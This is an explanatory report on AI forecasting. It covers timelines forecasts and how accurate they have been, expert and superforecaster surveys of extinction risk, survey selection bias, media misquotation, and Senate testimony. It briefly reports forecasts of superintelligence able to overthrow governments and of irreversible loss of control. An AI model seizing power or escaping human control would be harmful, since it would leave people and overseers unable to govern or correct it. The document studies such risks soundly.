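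Some researchers accept that AI will do much of the work of AI research but doubt that this will make progress explosive. Research also requires experiments, which take time and scarce computers. If AI speeds up a share h of the process by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − h) + h / k)

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If, hypothetically, that gain applied to 60% of the research process, the company would move only 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the company would move only 2.5 times as fast. Employees can therefore feel a huge acceleration while their company speeds up only modestly.

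The reply is that AI could also improve the other 40%, by choosing better experiments and getting more from the same computers. Lifland and colleagues therefore emphasise "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

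Many people already doubted the feedback before the report. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. Even assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median answer was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. A roughly twofold acceleration would not prove them wrong, but it happened without AI having taken over research from people.

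Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, still doubts that an intelligence explosion is imminent. He gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that even a 20% chance warranted a serious plan.

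The table lists the main forecasts by the date on which each person or company made them.

| Source | Event | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020; revised 2022 | Median around 2050; then around 2040 |
| Musk | AI more intelligent than any single human | Late 2024 | By the end of 2025 |
| Amodei | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 |
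| Altman | AGI, threshold not stated | 2025 | "Probably" before January 2029 |
| Karpathy | AGI, threshold not stated | October 2025 | About a decade away |
| Marcus | AGI, threshold not stated | November 2025 | Not before January 2029, and probably not this decade |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | April 2026; August 2026 | Median mid-2028; then November 2027 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | April 2026; August 2026 | Median mid-2030; then January 2030 |
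| Halstead | Automated coder | August 2026 | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | November 2026 | One-in-three chance within a year, without a slowdown |
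| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Reported November 2026 | Target of March 2028 |
| Wang | Superintelligence | November 2026 | "Arriving"; no date |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
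| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median 2040 |

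## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Nobody can yet judge the median forecasts of 2042, 2047 and 2050 for human-level AI, because those years have not come. Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but he gave no test that would settle whether he was right.

Probabilities are harder to score than deadlines. Grace and colleagues report that researchers who took the AI Impacts survey in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025. HLMI did not arrive, which is what should happen nine times out of ten if 10% is the right figure. Someone who had said 1% would have done slightly better, having given the actual outcome a 99% chance instead of 90%, but that ratio of 1.1 is far too small to show who understands AI better. Waiting until 2047 to score a 50% forecast would not help much either, because a 50%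 forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Forecasters normally demonstrate their accuracy over many questions. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten events they give a 10% chance will happen. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few settled forecasts for this check, so researchers look at nearer milestones, benchmark scores and whether people give stable answers when asked again.

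Stability is the weakest of these substitutes. The AI Impacts surveys asked in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after HLMI. Each time, the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Mostly different people gave these matching answers, which suggests the answers are not random, but a whole field can be wrong in the same way for years.

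The direction of changes is a little more informative. A careful forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it now. If her estimate is 40% today and she sees a one-in-four chance of news that would raise it to 70%, she must expect it to fall to 30% otherwise, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. The survey's HLMI date went from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only a hint that researchers have been adjusting too slowly.

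### A database of older predictions

People have been publishing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the collection from a literature search for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

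Armstrong converted each timeline to a single calendar year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker system or only for superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. There were few such cases, split about evenly between the two.

Armstrong and Sotala's paper is known for finding that people tend to put AI 15 to 25 years away, though its counts are for 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions the paper labels as expert, 21 (34%) fell in that range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Almost two-thirds of all the predictions therefore fell outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' clustering "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. They might prefer them because a breakthrough 20 years away is close enough to attract interest but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon. The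 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, though the sample is small.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It seems to be wrong, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wrongly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. This would have put an AI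 researcher who supported her date with a model among the non-experts, and could have put a journalist who relied on experts among the experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecaster's field.

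| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that human-level AI was 10–25 years away, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong warns that the data are "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group is more accurate, since most of the predicted dates are still in the future.

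AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and survey results that Wang and Potter had entered as one person's forecast. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's rules. When AI Impacts instead recorded when each person thought AI would become more likely than not, the median was 2037. Small differences in wording can matter a lot, since Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

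In the cleaned data, all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, and all six dates have passed. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to give one about a decade earlier than similar people who are surveyed. The comparison is rough, and only about half of the surveys it covers gave later dates, but it is a reason to be careful with lists of quoted predictions.

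### Milestones from the 2023 survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides a quicker test, because respondents also dated 39 narrower tasks. They gave 33 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. (The preprint says "all but four" would be, then lists six exceptions. Grace and colleagues corrected the number in the 2025 journal version.)

A task counts as "feasible" if a leading lab could do it with a year of work. So if a lab succeeds at a task in October 2026 after working on it for less than a year, the task was already feasible in October 2025. If no lab has demonstrated a task, that is much weaker evidence that it wasn't feasible, because the labs may not have tried. Nobody was appointed to judge the milestones, so the last column of the table is a judgment based on the public evidence.

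| Milestone | 50% date | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached, on indirect evidence |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached, on indirect evidence |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2033 or earlier | Gold-medal standard in a different contest |
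| Research and write a machine-learning paper good enough for a top conference | 2042 | Not reached in a small outside test |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Claimed by a company, with some machine-checked proofs |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Claimed by a company |

The payment site needs a front end, a back end and secure payments, and the AI must build it from specifications without further help. Redwood Research found that AIs often complete very large programming tasks if the results are easy to check, which suggests that they can build the site. However, it is harder for a developer to check that the site is secure than to check that a test payment goes through.

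Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and here the result must improve a benchmark score chosen in advance. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from a harder task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that AI agents did all the engineering when given the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. If AI can do that, it can probably fine-tune a model. Neither of these software forecasts was bad, since an event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 may easily happen by 2026.

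The same exercise is evidence against the claim that AI can already produce a good research paper, because the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the AI's results. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they give no reason to think the 2042 date is too late. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it says can do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The evidence for this is OpenAI's own measurements. Even if outsiders confirmed the claim, the system would not meet the survey's standard, because it works under human direction.

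The survey's forecasts may have been least accurate in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A valid Lean proof is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is new and interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

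The survey also required the AI to choose its own theorems and to do all this routinely, at the standard of a top journal. Referees could not have judged hundreds of manuscripts within weeks. If they eventually accept a good share, and the model worked alone, AI will have reached this milestone about 19 years before the survey's 50% date.

The claim about unsolved problems needs even more caution. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its October release included a proof of only a special case of another, the Hodge conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication to see whether mathematicians accept a solution. The survey didn't require a prize, so a proof that experts accepted sooner would count, and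 it would have come about 24 years earlier than forecast.

### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these arguments because the organizers set the question and scoring rule beforehand. The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

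Forecasters in one tournament predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group of forecasters had assigned to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks.

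| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on all four questions. These errors are related, however, because better language models raised all four results. Anyone who underestimated those models was likely to underestimate every result.

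The experts may have been more accurate about AI because specialists expect more from technology and AI moved quickly, rather than because they knew more about AI. The tournament also covered climate technology, which didn't move quickly, and there the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts thought machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, superforecasters thought 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

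Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant easily beat a sample of educated members of the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. It would have done terribly on AI benchmarks, so a good overall score is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

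The LEAP panel has also tended to underestimate AI progress, on the few results available. It forecast a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming-contest problems, but AI reached 33% on one of its problem sets. Problem sets can vary in difficulty, so a result on one is weaker evidence than a result on all of them.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year.

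The experts' figure almost exactly matches the older trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 by the end of December. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April, it grows to 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have done this calculation, but their answer implies they expected the recent acceleration to fade.

Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project compared events in 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027* and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised to about 75%. A development that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive in May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or in December 2027 at 75%. The group was assessing its own best-known forecast, though it still found that forecast too fast. The single percentage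 also averages very different kinds of progress.

In the same year, AI won an olympiad medal that the tournament's superforecasters had thought almost impossible, but it advanced more slowly than *AI 2027* described. The two results are compatible because the superforecasters had expected very little progress and Kokotajlo's group had expected a great deal.

### Do benchmark surprises mean earlier human-level AI?

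Experts have underestimated AI on benchmarks, but that doesn't necessarily mean they are underestimating it in general, or that human-level AI will come sooner than they say.

The argument holds only if people's long-range dates depend on the same beliefs as their short-range forecasts, which seems doubtful for the AI Impacts respondents. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared between 2016 and 2023, 15 moved to later dates, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. If researchers based their HLMI forecasts on their task forecasts, the dates should have moved in the same direction. In the tournament, too, the participants who did best on short-range questions held no distinctive views about long-term risks, and the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero.

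There is also a problem of arithmetic. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date is the date of the last one:

T(HLMI) = max(T1, T2, …, Tn)

Suppose the only tasks were proving theorems, writing software and wiring houses, and forecasters expected AI to master them in 2045, 2030 and 2048. If AI masters the first two in 2027, the forecasters were wrong by 18 and three years, but HLMI still arrives in 2048, when AI can wire houses. Benchmarks mostly measure computer work that is easy to score, so they provide little evidence about the tasks AI is likely to master last.

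For the same reason, the argument is much stronger for automated AI research. Programming and mathematics make up a large part of that work, so a surprise in either is direct evidence about when AI could do it. Automated research might then bring the other dates forward, including the one for wiring houses. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how much sooner those dates would come.

Even a relevant surprise can justify a large change of mind or almost none. Take two forecasters who both gave olympiad gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, as the tournament's experts did, and who both saw a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2035. The first thought gold was 35% likely if human-level AI was coming that soon and 2% likely if it wasn't. The second thought the figures were 11% and 8%, because she saw olympiad problems as a narrow skill. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

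P(early AI given gold) = P(early AI) × P(gold given early AI) / P(gold)

After the medal, the first forecaster should raise her estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2035 from 20% to 81%, while the second should raise hers only to 26%. They made the same forecast and were equally surprised, so they disagree about how much olympiad mathematics has in common with everything else.

High benchmark scores can also overstate ability. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions have turned up in training data. Companies also work hard on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure. A forecaster could therefore predict general ability correctly and still be wrong about the score.

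Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only more work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Continuing a trend is reasonable for grind, but nobody can use a trend to predict when someone will have a new idea. Rapid gains on benchmarks should bring human-level AI closer if it needs only more of what has already worked. But if LeCun is right that language models lack something essential, the gains could continue for years without bringing it closer.

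Abilities can also appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A jump in a lagging skill could bring human-level AI sooner, with no warning from earlier scores or from steady gains in other skills.

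Finally, forecasters may already have corrected for past errors. The LEAP panelists who gave 2050 knew about the olympiad result and had seen almost four years of AI progress since the tournament. Moving their date earlier because of what other people got wrong in 2022 would count the same evidence twice. Their low forecast for METR's measure suggests that they may not have adjusted enough, but we can't infer from it how many years earlier their date should be.

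A better test would be to ask the same people about a wide range of work, including physical jobs and tasks that no company is training AI for, and check whether they underestimate progress on all of it. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

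## How likely do experts think human extinction from AI is?

In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers more than extinction, though people often shorten it to a 10% chance of extinction. Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people alive in a world they no longer control. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that she and her colleagues worded the question broadly to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived.

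The survey software gave each respondent one of three versions of the question at random. The general version begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing", followed by the two outcomes. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a time limit to the general version, "within the next 100 years". Almost everyone also answered a separate question, in which they had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst of these was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

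| Question, October 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Terrorists might also use a perfectly obedient system to design a virus, for example. Yet respondents asked about losing control gave higher answers, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The lower mean in the last row may also be due to how the question was asked, since those respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

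The results from December 2024 were somewhat higher. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general version. With the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled, but opinion changed much less. About 47% of respondents across the three versions had already given at least 10% in 2023. Most people seem to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few percent of respondents change their minds. The mean on the general version rose by about two points.

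The mean is higher than the median because some answers are far above the median of 5%, while none can be more than five points below it. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the general version ran from 0% to 70%. Ten hypothetical answers of 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.3%, very close to the real figures. Without the 80% answer, the mean would fall to 9.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

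Respondents disagreed widely about the risk. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

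Nobody knows how much of the 10% is for literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a reason why extinction would be less likely than collapse. People live all over the world and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so if a disaster destroyed global institutions, something else would still have to kill all the survivors. AI Impacts could find out how large the share is by asking about extinction separately.

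### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics suspect that the AI Impacts figures are too high because researchers who worry about AI are more likely to take a survey about its future. Grace thinks the effect is probably small. The invitation does not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

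Her best evidence comes from a question on how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. The 5% median therefore did not result from large numbers of committed worriers answering the survey.

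But all these checks rely on people who opened the survey, and 85% of those invited in 2023 didn't take it. On the question about HLMI's long-run impact, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. That would take a difference of less than ten points between the two groups, which none of Grace's checks can rule out.

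The check on people who had given the subject little thought would also miss any researcher who had thought hard about extinction, decided the idea was silly and deleted the email because she recognized the survey. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link through which people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve did, and two of them objected to consequences they expected from the research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve replies from almost 20,000 invitations are too few to show how common such objections are.

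The known differences in participation between groups could bias the results in opposite directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also under-represented, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, described by Grace and colleagues, gives the critics some support. It went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and about 20% took part. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both AI Impacts surveys. Differences in the samples or question details could also explain the lower figure.

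Selection can have a large effect when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, used almost the same question as AI Impacts and found a mean answer of 50.5% among a Harvard audience before the event. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, though its question also had an extra qualification and came after more than two years of further AI progress. AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by keeping its invitation vague. Grace suggests measuring what remains by paying some invitees much more than $50. The critics would be right if the extra money brought in people who would otherwise have refused and those people gave lower estimates.

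### Forecasters and small probabilities

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. This question was narrower than the one AI Impacts asked, and did not count disempowerment. Grace and colleagues give the median for each group, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Group | Median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
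|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' 3% is fairly close to the 5% that AI Impacts respondents gave for a broader event over a longer period. The superforecasters' estimate is about one-eighth of the AI experts', although the two intervals overlap slightly. Participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risk, so past accuracy doesn't show which group is right.

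In 2026, the institute asked about a different event, the death of a tenth of humanity. That would be more than 800 million deaths, but over seven billion people would survive. Extinction would also count, so a consistent forecaster must give this event at least as high a probability as extinction from the same cause by the same date. But a forecaster could think such a disaster fairly likely and extinction almost impossible, so an answer to this question is not an estimate of extinction risk.

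Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In work connected with the tournament, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked two groups of college graduates about existential risk from AI. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, that group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's, a difference that would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

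AI researchers might react in the same way, in which case their 5% could mean only "unlikely". Grace doubts this, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to give a whole percentage would naturally choose 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave answers well above 5%. Those who had thought a lot about the subject had presumably come across other small risks, yet their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. She also points out that only one study has found such a large effect.

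These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' figures are a million times too high, but they don't show that 5% is right. Examples about lightning may make people's answers too low, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may make them too high. AI Impacts could test this on its own respondents by giving half of them the lightning examples and the "1 in X" format.

### Personal estimates in September 2026

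Individual researchers' estimates received much more attention after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Hubinger thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. This was not an official Anthropic estimate, and he later added that the risk from today's models was low. He was concerned that researchers had no plan for making superintelligence act as people intend.

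Hubinger's figure is similar to the survey's 10% but much more alarming, because he was estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, while the general survey question includes disempowerment and has no deadline. The deadline matters a lot. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance per decade would grow to 65% over a century, though Hubinger did not say that the risk would stay constant, and he may think most of it will come when superintelligence first appears.

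Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was more tentative. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning included no figure, and losing control would not necessarily kill everyone.

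All these figures are personal probabilities. When an insurer says that a driver has a 10% chance of making a claim, it has counted the claims of thousands of similar drivers. Nobody can do this for extinction caused by AI, because it has never happened. Hubinger's 10% is his own judgment of how likely it is, based on the evidence he has. A colleague could look at the same evidence and say 1%, perhaps because the two disagree about whether researchers will learn to control superintelligence in time.

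The 51% in the AI Impacts survey who gave at least a 10% chance are a share of the researchers who answered, so the figure measures how common an opinion is among them. Surveying ten times as many researchers would measure that share more precisely but provide no new evidence about extinction.

Well-known people's estimates range from near zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, Amodei at 10–25%, the researcher Yoshua Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Such lists are hard to interpret because, as the same work acknowledges, some people mean extinction and others mean permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe. They also over-represent people who are famous for their views on the subject.

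### How the figures change in quotation

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence with current methods, discussed the AI Impacts survey on the television channel TVW. He described the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it".

Scher gave the right number and correctly called it a median. But "kills us all" leaves out disempowerment, so it overstates what researchers had said about extinction. "If we keep building it" also adds a condition that was not in the question. As one reader commented on Hanania's article, some respondents may have given a low figure because they expected governments to step in. For example, if a researcher puts the overall risk at 10% but sees a 20% chance that governments will remove the danger by halting AI development, she must put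 the risk at 12.5% if development continues. Adding the condition could therefore make the survey result sound less alarming than it was.

Journalists made other mistakes with the 2023 results. Gizmodo reported "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the version about losing control had a median of 10%. The 5% came from the versions that did not mention control. IFLScience gave 5% as the mean, but the means for the two versions it described were 16.2% and 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports the 14.4% mean correctly but calls it "extinction risk".

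News reports changed the statements of September 2026 in the same way. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Anthropic safety researchers see a more than 10% chance that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". Hubinger had said "within the next decade", which runs until 2036. Coxon had set the end of the current decade as his deadline but had given no percentage. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance", though he had only called that estimate reasonable and had said that nobody knew how to estimate the chance.

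NDTV then contrasts Hinton's remark with an estimate it presents as less alarming, saying that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 separate risks and gave 18 of them each a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. These results therefore don't show whether Hinton's figure is too high.

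Asking a chatbot is not a good way to check the 10% figure either. Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the risk.

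## What have witnesses told legislators?

Since 2023, witnesses have given legislators dates for different events, from AI that can help someone make a biological weapon to AI that can do all of a company's research. Few gave a probability, and several who warned of human extinction gave no date. The predicted dates have moved closer. In May 2023, a witness told senators that AGI might be fifty years away. In September 2026, another witness told senators that AI companies had about even odds of automating their research within 27 months.

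### The Senate hearings of 2023

On May 16, 2023, the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal added that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered on that subject, describing GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as a tool that was good at tasks but not at whole jobs.

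Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared his industry would do significant harm to the world. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi quotes this line beside Altman's later testimony. Altman gave the senators no date or probability, and "quite wrong" could mean anything from election fraud to extinction.

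Marcus gave the latest date of any witness that year. Asked about jobs, he said that existing systems were too unreliable for AGI to be close, despite the excitement in the media. He said that when AGI did come, perhaps in fifty years, it would have profound effects on work, though he offered the fifty years only as a supposition. He still supported regulation, and wanted a safety review, similar to the one for new drugs, before companies released AI to the public.

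Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risks, rather than the technology itself. A rule on AI in hiring, for example, would be useful whether AGI was five or a hundred years away.

The same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on July 25, 2023. Amodei testified that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists and found that AI could supply, incompletely and unreliably, some of the steps in making a biological weapon that are hard to find in textbooks or online. He saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued, AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, which would allow many more people to attempt a large attack.

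That period ended in July 2026, but the forecast is hard to score. Amodei predicted a risk that AI would have the ability, so he could be right even if AI did not have it. He also did not name a test for whether an AI could supply every step, and nobody could safely run the most direct test.

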